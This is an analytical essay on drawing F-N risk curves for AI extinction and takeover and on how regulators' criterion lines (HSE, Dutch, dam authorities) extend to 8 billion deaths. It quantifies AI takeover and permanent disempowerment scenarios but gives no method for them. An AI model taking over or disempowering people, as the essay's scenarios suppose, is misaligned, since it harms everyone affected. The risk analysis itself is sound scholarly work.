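For small tolls, H − N is almost the same as H, so x is about log N minus 9.90 and the accident part of the plot keeps its shape. The right-hand half mirrors the left, counting survivors instead of deaths. Extinction lies infinitely far to the right, as it did under Cirillo and Taleb's transformation, so it needs its own column after a break in the axis. An analyst who counts fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, as the 2022 tournament did, could instead end the axis at 6.2 and put the mass there.

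The choice of scale affects who seems to agree with whom. Levin expects about 89% of people to die on average if AI takes over, while Greenblatt expects about 50%. Nate Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky expect almost everyone to die. Levin remarks that his figure is arithmetically closer to theirs but geometrically closer to Greenblatt's. He gives no calculation, but the log-odds reproduce his remark. In percentage points, 89 is 39 away from 50 and only 11 away from 100. On the log-odds axis, 50% is at 0, 89% is at 0.91 and 99% is at 2.00, so Levin is nearer to Greenblatt than to anyone who expects more than about 98.5% of people to die. (All these percentages are averages over very different outcomes, so they share the weakness of the average dam failure.)

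The new axis has drawbacks. The worked example's plateau would stretch over about nine-tenths of the figure instead of four-fifths. A criterion line with a slope of 1 would no longer be straight. It would fall steadily on the left and then flatten, because the limit only halves between half of humanity and everyone. The axis also implies a value judgement. The distance between 5,000 and 500 survivors is the same as the distance between 50% and 91% dead, which seems right only to someone who cares mainly about whether humanity can recover.

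It is therefore better suited to a second, smaller plot of takeovers alone, whose vertical axis shows the share that kill at least a given fraction of people. If the horizontal axis ran from 1% dead to 5,000 survivors over the same 15 centimetres, the 50% mark would be 3.7 centimetres from the left edge and the 99% mark 7.3 centimetres. On the earlier reading of Levin's numbers, his curve would fall only from 100% to 78% between the 1% and 99% marks. Greenblatt's would start at about 77% and fall to about 25% by the right-hand edge. A reader could see at once that the two disagree about the middle of the range.

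### One curve or several?

The figures so far have used 10^-4 as if it were a known number, but published estimates differ by a factor of more than 1,000. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), opinions on the chance of doom range from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance at 10% to 20% and calls all such numbers a "wild guess". An analyst needs a deadline to convert such a percentage into a yearly frequency, and the estimates in the Axios list have none.

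Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, offered a way to draw this kind of uncertainty. They use "frequency" for what people would count if they repeated an activity many times, even if only in a thought experiment, and "probability" for a degree of belief. An analyst who does not know the frequency can give each possible frequency a probability, an approach they call "probability of frequency".

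The result is a family of F-N curves, each labelled with a confidence level. For a given death toll, for example, the analyst is 90% confident that events with at least that toll are no more frequent than the height of the 90% curve.

Suppose ordinary accidents are the same as before, but an analyst gives 10% weight to an extinction frequency of 10^-3 a year and 90% to a frequency of 10^-8 a year. The mean is 0.1 × 10^-3 + 0.9 × 10^-8, which is almost exactly 10^-4. The median is 10^-8 and the 95th percentile is 10^-3.

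| Deaths | Median curve | Mean curve | 95th-percentile curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-3 | 1.1 × 10^-3 | 2 × 10^-3 |
| 100 | 10^-5 | 1.1 × 10^-4 | 1.01 × 10^-3 |
| 1 million | 1.1 × 10^-8 | 10^-4 | 10^-3 |
| 8 billion (H) | 10^-8 | 10^-4 | 10^-3 |
| Expected deaths per year | 80 | 800,000 | 8 million |

The mean curve is the one from the worked example, but the analyst does not believe it shows the true frequency. The analyst thinks extinction is either ten times more frequent than the curve shows or 10,000 times less frequent. The curve would look the same if the analyst had good evidence that the frequency was exactly 10^-4. The difference between these two states of knowledge matters when deciding whether to pay for research, because research might show which hypothesis is true.

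The median curve has the opposite fault. It bends only at about 100,000 deaths and looks harmless, because a 10% chance that extinction is fairly frequent has no effect on a median. Percentiles can also jump. Here the 90th is 10^-8 and the 91st is 10^-3, so a report that prints the conventional "90% confidence" curve would narrowly miss the danger.

Kaplan and Garrick show that the expected frequency at a given level of damage equals the probability of that damage, so someone who wants the chance of extinction next year, or the expected deaths, needs the mean. But they argue that communicating a risk takes a curve, and ultimately a family of curves, rather than a single number.

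The same reasoning applies to forecasters who disagree. In the 2023 exercise with worried and sceptical participants, the two groups' medians were about 2.9 × 10^-3 and 1.6 × 10^-5 a year. An analyst who thinks each group is equally likely to be right should use the arithmetic mean, about 1.5 × 10^-3. The geometric mean, 2.1 × 10^-4, is about a seventh of that. It would suit noisy measurements of the same quantity with errors that multiply, but the two groups seem to have different theories of what AI will do. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is always at least half the higher estimate, so the weight given to the worried group matters much more than the sceptics' exact number.

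Medians are also unsafe to add. Suppose there are ten independent routes to extinction, each with the same two possible frequencies and weights as before. The ten medians add up to 10^-7. But there is a 65% chance that at least one route has the higher frequency, so the median of the total is 10^-3, 10,000 times larger. Means can be added, and here they total 10^-3. For much the same reason, the Bureau of Reclamation stopped adding lower and upper bounds to draw uncertainty bands around a dam's total risk. Its users had also begun to treat the bands as objective science and hesitated to change them, even when they did not match what the team knew.

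For the two-hypothesis example, the analyst should draw the mean curve as a solid line and each hypothesis as a thin line labelled with its weight and frequency: "10% weight: 10^-3 a year" and "90% weight: 10^-8 a year". A shaded band from 10^-8 to 10^-3 would be worse because it would suggest that the values in between are plausible. Where opinion is spread over a range, the analyst could instead draw the 5th, 50th and 95th percentile curves alongside the mean.

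### An event that can happen only once

The F-N curve for accidents at a chemical plant can be read as a count of events per year. Extinction can happen only once, so the height of its dot is a hazard rate, meaning the chance per year that humanity dies out given that it has survived until then. At 10^-4 a year, humanity has a 95% chance of dying out within 30,000 years. Reading the rate as a count would instead give three extinctions and 24 billion deaths, which is three times the world population.

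Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, distinguishes situations that repeat, for which a frequency is natural, from "one shot" situations such as a mission to Mars, for which the analyst can only give a degree of confidence. Extinction is a one-shot situation, unlike ordinary accidents. Kaplan prefers to imagine a one-shot situation as a thought experiment that someone could run many times, and then to express uncertainty about the resulting frequency. That justifies putting ordinary accidents and extinction on one plot, as long as the label doesn't suggest that anyone has counted extinctions.

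Over a century the distinction hardly affects the numbers. It matters more over longer periods, particularly when the frequency itself is uncertain.

| Period | Chance of extinction if the rate is exactly 10^-4 | Chance of extinction with the 10%/90% mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1.0% | 0.95% |
| 1,000 years | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 10,000 years | 63% | 10% |

With the mixture, every century humanity survives is some evidence for the lower frequency. After 1,000 years without extinction, the weight on the higher frequency would have fallen from 10% to about 3.9%, and the mean hazard rate from 10^-4 to about 3.9 × 10^-5. The mean curve therefore applies only to the near future.

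A simple precaution is to have the vertical axis show the chance of at least one event of N or more deaths in a stated period. For the worked example and the next 100 years, the curve would start at 10.4% for one death, pass 2.0% at ten and 1.1% at 100, and end at 1.0% for everyone. No one could read that as a series of extinctions. However, the analyst would have to convert the usual criterion lines, which are in frequencies per year. If the plot keeps frequencies, a label such as "chance per year, if it has not happened yet" and the years it covers are enough.

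### Disempowerment with few deaths

The hardest outcome to draw is one in which AI takes permanent control and hardly anyone dies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this happens with a frequency of 3 × 10^-4 a year, three times that of extinction, and kills 20 people. On the deaths axis, it raises the curve by 3 × 10^-4 between one death and 20 and has no effect further right. It adds 0.006 expected deaths a year to the 800,000 from extinction. A reader would take it for a moderately serious industrial accident. If it killed nobody, it would lie at N = 0 and not appear on the plot.

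Loss of control could be the larger of the two problems. Freitas-Groff (2023) used historical comparisons to estimate how much control advanced AI would gain over the world, and found that the expected degree of control was far higher than the chance of extinction. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, points out that a takeover without extinction would still disempower people and probably make the future much less good. He also thinks people alive today could suffer outcomes as bad as death or worse.

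One solution is a second plot with a different horizontal axis. TU Delft notes that a risk curve can use any measurable quantity, but that some harms are difficult to measure. The area of wetland that a flood damages, for example, may be a poor measure of the real harm, because the wetland might recover quickly or slowly. Loss of control is also difficult to measure. The analyst could plot the number of people living under an AI's rule, but that number would not reflect how harsh the rule was or whether it would ever end. A permanent global takeover would also put everyone under the AI's rule, so the new plot would have its own point mass at H.

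Kaplan and Garrick describe a version that would still show deaths, in which damage has several components and a surface or table replaces the curve. Their example is a train carrying spent nuclear fuel, with the number of people exposed down the side of the table, the radiation dose along the top and a probability in each cell. A table for AI could have deaths down the side and the extent of lost control along the top. It would separate a bloodless takeover from a war that people win, but an analyst would have to estimate a probability for every cell, and even a single probability of extinction is hard to justify.

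The second solution is a separate category, drawn as a column next to the one for extinction and labelled "Permanent loss of control, most people survive", with a dot at 3 × 10^-4. This needs no unit of harm, but someone still has to decide what counts as permanent and how much control people must lose. Placing the columns side by side also suggests that the two outcomes are equally bad. Merging them would be worse. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) objects to the phrase in his title, which he takes from Samuel Marks, by asking what outcomes could be similarly bad. Without an answer, nobody can tell what a dot for the merged category measures.

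The third solution is to convert disempowerment into a number of deaths. If it is 10% as bad as extinction, the analyst plots it at 800 million "equivalent deaths", and it contributes 240,000 a year. At 1% it contributes 24,000, and at 100% 2.4 million, three times as much as extinction. The result depends mainly on a value judgement that most readers won't notice, and F(N) is no longer the frequency of events that kill N people. The analyst would also have to plot an outcome worse than extinction beyond 8 billion, where the axis has no meaning.

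People already make conversions like this informally. Summarizing his exercise, Freitas-Groff is inclined to say that AI will erode human autonomy over 10% of our future, a rough midpoint between the likelihood of extinction and the degree of AI influence. Greenblatt's definition of death includes scanning people's brains into computers if they would object to it on reflection, so even his death tolls count some outcomes as equivalent to death. People also disagree about the total against which losses should be measured. Benthall describes the greatest possible loss as all human life from the date of extinction until the sun burns out, which is far more than the 8 billion people alive now. On that measure, disempowerment that lasts for millions of years could be almost as bad as extinction or only slightly bad, depending on how people live under it.

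A separate column is the least misleading choice, because the death tolls then count only deaths and readers can compare the harms themselves. It may be hard to find a number for that column. The 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers covers both columns, so an analyst who uses it should print it across the two as a joint figure.

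## What does a criterion line demand when it is extended to the whole population?

The worked example's curve fails against the criterion line 10^-2/N, which allows an event with 8 billion deaths at most once in 800 billion years. The line passes through the limit that HSE proposed in 2001 for accidents at major industrial sites, and several other regulators use stricter lines. Extending such a line to the whole population takes one division, but regulators set these lines with chemical works and dams in mind.

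### What the official lines rest on

HSE's limit is a single point. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The limit goes back to Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived around large industrial installations. Parliament discussed studies of the danger, and ministers judged the risk remaining after improvements to be just tolerable. An advisory committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous goods.

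The limit covers one activity at a time, such as a chemical site, a pipeline or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. HSE meant it particularly for hazards that people have some choice about accepting, and warned that it might not be valid for very different risks, such as floods from a burst dam or crushing in sports crowds. HSE gave no slope and referred readers elsewhere for ways to extend the point to other death tolls, so anyone who draws a line through the point has to choose the slope.

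The Dutch line for industrial installations is 10^-3/N², and it applies to each facility separately. At 50 deaths, it is 500 times stricter than HSE's point. Severe accidents shaped the Dutch policy. The deadliest that TU Delft mentions is the 1984 Bhopal gas leak, which killed an estimated 3,000 people.

A formula that a Dutch committee on flood defences proposed for whole countries reproduces the same line:

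E + 3σ ≤ 100β.

E is the expected number of deaths a year from an activity nationwide, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the toll varies from year to year. The factor β reflects how willingly people take the risk, and is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving and 0.01 for living near a factory. With β at 0.03 and the allowance split among 1,000 installations, the frequency limit for each installation is 10^-3/N². N is squared because a rare accident with N deaths and frequency f has a standard deviation of about N√f, so keeping that constant means f must fall a hundredfold whenever N rises tenfold.

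The committee based its values on accident statistics, assuming that existing accident rates reflect what society has come to accept. FERC points out that such data must come from risks similar to the one under study, and quotes the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's warning that standards based on involuntary decisions enshrine "the injustices of the past".

Dam authorities in the United States, Canada and Australia use 10^-3/N. According to FERC, their guidelines build on the work of HSE and the Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD), although HSE had named burst dams as a case where its own limit might not apply. The Bureau of Reclamation also has evidence from its own dams. Its *Rationale Used to Develop Reclamation's Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011) explains a separate limit of 10^-4 a year on the failure of any dam, whatever the death toll. When Teton Dam failed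 in 1976, the agency had about 10,300 dam-years of experience and one failure, or roughly 10^-4 a year, so meeting the limit means failing less often than that.

Hong Kong's civil engineering department, CEDD (2025), remarks in a note on landslide risk that setting a limit is "by no means a scientific matter alone". When it wrote, there was no international or national standard for landslide risk assessment, and extinction is much less like a chemical plant accident than a landslide is.

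### The limit at 8 billion deaths

The world population is 160 million times HSE's figure of 50 deaths. Extending the criterion line that far lowers the permitted frequency by a factor of 160 million if the slope is 1, and by the square of that factor if the slope is 2.

| Line | Formula | Limit at 1,000 deaths, per year | Limit at 8 billion deaths, per year | One event in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
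| HSE's point, slope 1 | 0.01/N | 10^-5 | 1.25 × 10^-12 | 800 billion years |
| Dam authorities | 0.001/N | 10^-6 | 1.25 × 10^-13 | 8 trillion years |
| HSE's point, slope 2 | 0.5/N² | 5 × 10^-7 | 7.8 × 10^-21 | 1.3 × 10^20 years |
| Dutch installations | 0.001/N² | 10^-9 | 1.6 × 10^-23 | 6.4 × 10^22 years |

Even the most lenient of these limits allows only one extinction in nearly 60 times the universe's age of about 14 billion years. The two lines through HSE's point differ only by a factor of two at 100 deaths, where a safety engineer might reasonably not care which one a regulator picked, but they differ by a factor of 160 million at 8 billion deaths.

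The Dutch limit would stay very low even if the national allowance were split among fewer than 1,000 installations, as it would be for the far smaller number of companies building the most advanced AI. If a single activity used the whole allowance, the limit would be 1.6 × 10^-20 a year. If the regulator also treated the risk as generously as mountain climbing, with β at 100, the limit would rise to 1.7 × 10^-13 a year, which is still stricter than the limit given by extending HSE's point with a slope of 1.

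Regulators also limit the risk to each person, and these limits do not depend on how many people are exposed. HSE's limit is one in 10,000 (10^-4) a year for people who did not choose a risk but bear it for the benefit of society as a whole. Extinction kills everyone, so its yearly frequency is also each person's yearly chance of dying from it. The worked example's 10^-4 therefore equals HSE's individual limit, though it is 80 million times the frequency allowed by the line for groups. It exceeds the individual limits for hazardous installations in Hong Kong (10^-5) and for homes near Dutch plants (10^-6) by factors of only 10 and 100.

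The Bureau of Reclamation defends its 10^-4 limit on dam failure by comparing it with the average American's chance of dying from any cause, which is about 0.9% a year, or 90 times higher. By the same reasoning, a yearly extinction risk of 10^-4 would add little to anyone's existing risk of dying. That is true for each person, but it doesn't account for everyone dying together. Regulators drew lines for groups because individual limits don't reflect how many people would die at once, and HSE notes that its individual limits rarely decide a case.

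### Comparison with natural extinction

HSE valued F-N curves partly because they let it compare industrial accidents with the natural disasters that society has to live with. For extinction, *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) puts an upper bound on the natural rate. Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a constant yearly chance μ of wiping it out, the chance of surviving that long would be exp(−200,000 × μ). This is below one in a million if μ is one in 14,000, so a natural rate that high is almost impossible. It is 10% if μ is one in 87,000, so the true rate is probably lower still. The longer survival of the genus *Homo* suggests a rate below one in 870,000.

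Only survivors can examine such a record, but the three researchers argue that this is unlikely to bias the bounds. The bounds apply only to natural causes, so they put no limit on the risk from AI. The worked example's 10^-4 a year is higher than all three bounds.

The slope-1 limit of 1.25 × 10^-12 is about 900,000 times lower than the tightest bound on the natural rate, though the natural rate could be far below that bound. But Morrison and his colleagues considered a dinosaur-killing type of impact with a frequency of 10^-8 a year and almost no survivors. That frequency alone would be 8,000 times the slope-1 limit and more than 600 trillion times the limit set by the Dutch line.

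The limits are still defensible, because HSE wrote its limit for hazards that people can refuse, unlike asteroids. But while the asteroid risk remains, lowering a man-made extinction risk from 10^-10 to 10^-12 a year would hardly change humanity's chance of survival, and the money would do more good if it were spent on reducing the asteroid risk.

### Where regulators stop the line

None of the dam charts extends close to 8 billion deaths. FERC's 2016 chart and the US Army Corps of Engineers' 2014 chart both end at 10,000 deaths and at a frequency of 10^-8 a year. Extended to the whole population, their sloping line would reach a death toll 800,000 times the charts' maximum, at a frequency 80,000 times lower than their minimum. Most of the regulators also alter the line well before it reaches the edge of the chart.

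In 1994 ANCOLD became the first to stop its line from falling, setting a floor at 10^-6 a year. In 2003 it raised the floor to 10^-5 for existing dams and left it at 10^-6 for new ones. ANCOLD admitted that the floors were "without precedent". It set them at what it judged to be the lowest risks that anyone can realistically assure with present technology and methods of estimation. Many old dams were built with poor techniques, and no repair could bring them fully up to modern safety standards. The choice was to accept the floor or abandon the dam, and ANCOLD thought the benefits of dams justified accepting it.

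The dam safety committee of New South Wales treats existing dams as a special case if they could kill more than 1,000 people at an estimated frequency below one in a million a year. The committee thought society would see such a loss as a catastrophe on an international scale, so costly that the federal government might have to step in. It also had little confidence in any frequency estimate below one in 100,000 a year. It therefore decides these cases by critically reviewing the risks and the costs and benefits of alternatives.

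In the same region, FERC similarly examines how much confidence the estimate deserves, expects full compliance with its essential engineering guidelines and decides each case on its merits.

The Bureau of Reclamation's 2003 guideline used a sloping line that ran on to very low frequencies, which led its staff to extrapolate floods and earthquakes into a range where the results were unreliable. In 2011 the Bureau ended the slope at 1,000 deaths and 10^-6 a year and reserved the area beyond for special care. It declined to set a floor below which nobody need consider further safety measures. It also declined to set a maximum death toll, because that might have forced it to close extremely valuable dams however unlikely they were to fail.

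In 2022 the Bureau of Reclamation redrew its guideline to level off at 10^-6 a year, citing diminishing returns. Without the level stretch, dams with less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year would compete for money with dams that are much more dangerous and easier to fix. Even for dams below the guideline, the agency expects its staff to look harder for improvements the more people a dam could kill. It says the guideline is for its own dams and is not a claim about what society should tolerate.

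The Hong Kong Planning Department applies its criterion line to installations such as gas depots and chlorine stores. At 1,000 deaths, the line drops vertically to a frequency of once in a billion years "in order to avoid major disasters".

An analyst could carry these endings across to the world population just as easily as the slopes.

| Ending of the line | Limit at 8 billion deaths, per year | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Expected deaths per year at the limit |
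|---|---|---|---|
| ANCOLD's floor for existing dams (2003) | 10^-5 | 0.1% | 80,000 |
| Bureau of Reclamation's level stretch (2022) | 10^-6 | 0.01% | 8,000 |
| Hong Kong Planning Department's vertical drop | 10^-9 | 0.00001% | 8 |
| Dam authorities' slope without any ending | 1.25 × 10^-13 | about 10^-11 | 0.001 |

Counting the Dutch line, the highest and lowest official limits differ by a factor of 10,000 at 1,000 deaths and by a factor of about 6 × 10^17 at 8 billion. Freitas-Groff's lowest estimate of the extinction risk from AI, about 2 × 10^-6 a year, would fall below ANCOLD's floor and so meet its limit. But it would be twice the Bureau of Reclamation's limit and 1.6 million times HSE's with a slope of 1.

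The floors fit AI poorly in one respect. ANCOLD's argument concerns existing dams that towns depend on for water. An AI system that nobody has built is more like a new dam, and not building it is a real option. If regulators accepted 80,000 expected deaths a year from such a system because they couldn't estimate anything smaller, they would be treating their own ignorance as a reason to allow it.

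### Why nobody could show that the limit is met

The regulators' doubts begin at about one in 100,000 or one in a million a year, and the extended lines start roughly a million times lower. Experience can't verify frequencies that low. If something has not happened in t years, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only frequencies above about 3/t a year. Showing that a system meets the slope-1 limit this way would take 2.4 trillion years without an extinction.

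The alternative is an argument: a model of the system from which an engineer calculates that the frequency is below the limit. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, analyse what such a calculation is worth. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The engineer's calculation gives only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. The second term covers the possibility that the theory is wrong, that the model leaves something out or that somebody made a mistake in the calculation. When the calculated risk is tiny, the second term dominates. Ord and his colleagues use the rate at which scientific journals retract papers to estimate roughly how often published arguments are flawed.

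Suppose an argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the yearly risk of extinction is one in a million. The second term is then 10^-9 a year, which is 800 times the slope-1 limit, whatever risk the engineer calculated. For that argument alone to meet the limit, its chance of being flawed would have to be below about one in 800,000.

Several arguments would help if they were independent. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both fail is one in a million, and the second term drops to 10^-12, just under the limit. Meeting the Dutch line would take six such arguments. But real arguments about the same system tend to rely on the same theory and often on the same people, so they can fail together. The 10^-12 figure also assumes a fallback risk of one in a million a year, which is optimistic for AI. With the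 worked example's fallback risk of 10^-4, two independent arguments leave a risk of 10^-10 a year, 80 times the limit.

Very capable people make mistakes of this kind. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, expected about six megatons but got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel would contribute almost nothing.

The true frequency may well be zero even if the argument has a possible flaw. But a regulator has to decide based on what people can show, and a limit of 10^-12 a year requires more certainty than any argument about a new technology has ever provided.

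### The particle colliders

Physicists have already had a version of this dispute. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, New York, in 2000, some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched, and eventually the Earth, into more of itself. A review by Busza, Jaffe, Sandweiss and Wilczek found the theoretical case against this compelling, and also noted that cosmic rays have struck the Moon at enormous energies for billions of years without destroying it. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz drew a similar conclusion from the survival of stars, and put the chance of a catastrophe below 2 × 10^-8.

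Both groups were giving a ceiling and thought the real risk was far lower or zero. But some of those involved suggested that the ceilings were reassuring enough without the theory. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004) that, with 6 billion people alive, a chance of 2 × 10^-8 allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious ceiling in the Brookhaven review allows up to 60,000. He argued that no laboratory would get permission for an experiment on the grounds that it would kill at most 120 people.

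Kent then used established rules for radiation exposure to derive a limit consistent with policy elsewhere. Placing no value on future generations, he arrived at about 10^-15 a year. He thought that allowing for risk aversion and future lives could justify a limit many orders of magnitude lower. His figure is about 1,000 times stricter than the limit given by extending a line with a slope of 1 from HSE's point. If the collider ran for ten years, the upper bound on risk inferred from the stars would be about 1,600 times too high even for the more lenient HSE line.

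The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised the same worries, this time mainly about microscopic black holes. Physicists replied that if such black holes were both possible and dangerous, cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarf stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and his co-authors used this case as their main example. They wanted more work on the chance that the safety argument was flawed and on how many expected deaths would be acceptable, but they did not claim that the collider was dangerous.

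Colliders are about the most favourable case there could be for verifying a limit on extinction, because the theory is well tested and cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years while leaving planets intact. Even so, the tightest upper limits from observation in the Brookhaven dispute were far too high to meet any extended criterion line, and physicists had to rely on theory for the rest. AI has no comparable record, because no natural process has been producing machines more capable than people.

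### A limit made for extinction

Kent borrowed his limit from radiation policy. Bruce Tonn's *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* (2009) instead bases its limit on three duties to the people who come after us: to treat them fairly, to let humanity complete its unfinished business and to keep their options open. Tonn concludes that the acceptable risk of extinction is about 10^-20 a year.

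That is close to the 7.8 × 10^-21 obtained by extending HSE's point with a slope of 2, but the agreement is probably a coincidence. The slope of 2 expresses a dislike of large accidents among people alive at the time, while Tonn is concerned with people who would never be born.

Tonn's limit is also the hardest of all to use. Impacts that would kill nearly everyone are a trillion times more frequent than the limit allows, so humanity has always exceeded it. To comply, an AI developer would need a safety argument with less than a 10^-14 chance of being wrong, even if a wrong argument meant only a one-in-a-million risk of extinction each year.

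## Does passing or failing the line tell us anything about extinction?

The worked example's extinction frequency of 10^-4 would exceed any limit a regulator might extend to 8 billion deaths, from ANCOLD's floor of 10^-5 a year to Tonn's 10^-20. How much we can learn from that result depends on how the test works. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that criterion lines give inconsistent verdicts and can lead to unreasonable conclusions.

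### One ratio decides

Evans and Høj write v for the intolerability of a system, the largest ratio of its curve F(N) to the criterion line C(N):

v = maximum of F(N)/C(N) over all N.

A curve passes if v is 1 or less. A regulator who uses the line to choose between two designs will prefer the one with the smaller v. Decision theorists call this a minimax rule because it minimises a maximum. The rule compares the designs only at the worst point on each curve.

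Suppose an engineer offers two designs for a plant, and the line is 0.01/N. The first design has one possible accident, which kills 100 people and happens 1.1 × 10^-4 times a year. The limit at 100 deaths is 10^-4, so v is 1.1 and the design fails. The second design's curve touches the line at every whole number of deaths up to 1,000, like one of the facilities in Høj's calculation, so v is 1 and the design passes. But the design that passes kills 0.075 people a year on average, nearly seven times as many as the 0.011 killed by the design that fails.

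### Merging and dividing risks

Evans and Verlander thought the inconsistency was the more serious fault. They argued that if two systems are each just tolerable, the two together should also be just tolerable, provided the regulator adds their limits. A counter-example in the paper by Evans and Høj shows that lines don't guarantee this. In one system, an accident that kills ten people happens 0.1 times a year. In the other, an accident that kills 100 people happens 0.01 times a year. The regulator's limit for each system is 1/N, so both lie exactly on their lines and v is 1 for each.

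Together they have a limit of 2/N. Accidents with ten or more deaths now have a frequency of 0.11 against a limit of 0.2, a ratio of 0.55. At 100 deaths the ratio is 0.5. So v is 0.55, and the combined system passes comfortably although nothing has become safer.

The same arithmetic can make two systems that fail separately pass when merged. If both accidents were 50% more frequent, each system would fail with a v of 1.5, but together they would pass with a v of 0.825. Each system uses up its allowance only at the right-hand end of its own curve, so merging them lets each use what the other leaves unused. Expected fatalities don't have this problem because they add. In the original example, each system kills one person a year on average, and together they kill two.

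Two AI companies that both exceed a limit on extinction could not get under it by merging, because both use up their allowances at the same death toll, H. The merged company's ratio of frequency to limit at H would be the average of the two. But a company could get under the limit by merging with one that poses no extinction risk. On the line 10^-2/N, a developer with an extinction frequency of 2 × 10^-12 a year is at 1.6 times the limit. If it bought a hotel chain with an equal allowance, the ratio would fall to 0.8.

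The number of allowances matters more for AI than for chemical plants, because ten plants in ten towns mostly threaten different people, while ten AI developers threaten the same 8 billion. If each developer exactly met the limit, everyone alive would face ten times the permitted risk. A regulator could avoid this by dividing one allowance among the developers, as Lewis's hypothetical oil company did with its 30 facilities, but it would then have to estimate how many developers there would be.

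### The worked example comes down to one comparison

In the worked example, the ratio of the curve to the line is

F(N)/C(N) = (10^-3/N + 10^-4) / (10^-2/N) = 0.1 + 0.01 × N.

It rises with every extra death and reaches 80,000,000.1 at H. Ordinary accidents contribute the 0.1 and extinction contributes the rest.

| Change to the worked example | v | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80,000,000.1 | 800,000 |
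| Ordinary accidents half as frequent | 80,000,000.05 | 800,000 |
| Ordinary accidents 1,000 times more frequent | 80,000,100 | 800,023 |
| Extinction half as frequent | 40,000,000.1 | 400,000 |

In the third row, the activity has a fatal accident every year instead of every 1,000 years, yet v barely changes. The result depends only on how m (10^-4) compares with C(H) (1.25 × 10^-12). Ordinary accidents could affect it only if m were around 10^-12 or lower.

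Evans and Verlander recommended minimising the expected disutility, or average harm, of accidents instead. If harm means the number of deaths, the rest of the curve still has little effect on the result, as the last column shows. The point mass adds m × H to the expected deaths and, on a slope-1 line, m × H/C to v, so the two contributions differ only by the constant factor C. Evans and Verlander's criticism is strong for a railway or a chemical works, where deaths come from accidents of many sizes. It matters much less for a curve with a point mass this large, because the worst point accounts for nearly all the expected deaths.

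The largest ratio isn't always at H, however. Greenblatt's figures imply that roughly 25% of takeovers end in extinction and roughly 52% kill about half of humanity. If takeovers happened 4 × 10^-4 times a year, the ratio would be about 1.2 × 10^8 at 4 billion deaths and 8 × 10^7 at 8 billion. With a slope of 2, the ratio would be larger at extinction. The slope therefore determines which disaster has the largest ratio in this example, but the risk fails the test with either slope.

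### What the plot is still good for

Regulators who use lines rarely claim that a line alone can settle a decision. HSE calls its criteria guidelines to interpret with common sense, and says the F-N method "has proved a helpful tool if used sensibly". The Bureau of Reclamation warns that both its risk estimates and its guidelines are inexact, so a dam's position on the chart is never enough to justify repairing it or leaving it alone, and Bureau staff must also make a reasoned case for the decision.

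A line can work well for sorting many installations. When HSE estimated the group risks around Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites, about 50 exceeded its limit, so inspectors knew where to look first. The Bureau has a limited budget and 360 dams and dikes, some of which plot above its guideline and some below.

The limit can sort risks only if some of them pass. Even Freitas-Groff's lowest estimate of the extinction risk from AI is more than a million times the limit, so the limit can't sort these risks. The regulator could still rank AI developers by v, but the ranking would be the same as ranking them by m, which doesn't require a curve.

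The plot can still show which kinds of event cause the risk. The example chart in the Bureau of Reclamation's manual has separate markers for normal operation, floods and earthquakes, so an engineer can see which weakness to repair. An analyst could do the same for AI, with separate curves for factory accidents, cyberattacks on hospitals, engineered pathogens and takeover. A factory inspector might care only about the first curve. In the worked example, ordinary accidents pass when taken alone, but the combined verdict doesn't show this.

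### Would public reaction justify a steeper slope?

A steeper slope would make the limit on extinction even lower, so the reasons for choosing one matter. Regulators most often cite the public and political reaction to large accidents. According to HSE's *Understanding and responding to societal concerns*, societal concerns arise from hazards that could damage the institutions responsible for protecting people, "eg Parliament or the Government of the day". Its examples are nuclear power, railway travel and the genetic modification of organisms. HSE adds that a disaster can destroy trust in the company, the regulator and the government even if the safety arrangements were very good.

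The 1999 train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed about 30 people, is an example of this. UKOPA (2025), an association of British pipeline operators, reports that the collision led to a public inquiry, doubts about the rail industry and its regulator, and large costs and staffing changes at HSE.

All of these harms fall on survivors. If an AI killed everyone, there would be no inquiry and nobody left to lose trust in the government. So the extra harm from public reaction may grow with the death toll over a wide range, but it must fall back to zero when everyone dies (N = H). If public reaction were the only reason for a slope of 2, the line should turn upwards near its right-hand end and rejoin the slope-1 line at H.

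A limit line that rose with the number of deaths would not allow any more extinction risk on an F-N plot. F(4 billion) includes extinctions, so an extinction risk above the limit at 4 billion deaths would break that limit even if it met the higher one at 8 billion.

When Høj's calculation is extended to the whole population, the slope is far removed from its justification. At the value he uses for preventing one death, a slope of 2 would put the cost of extinction at about 4.5 × 10^26 Swiss francs, or more than 4 trillion years of the world's output.

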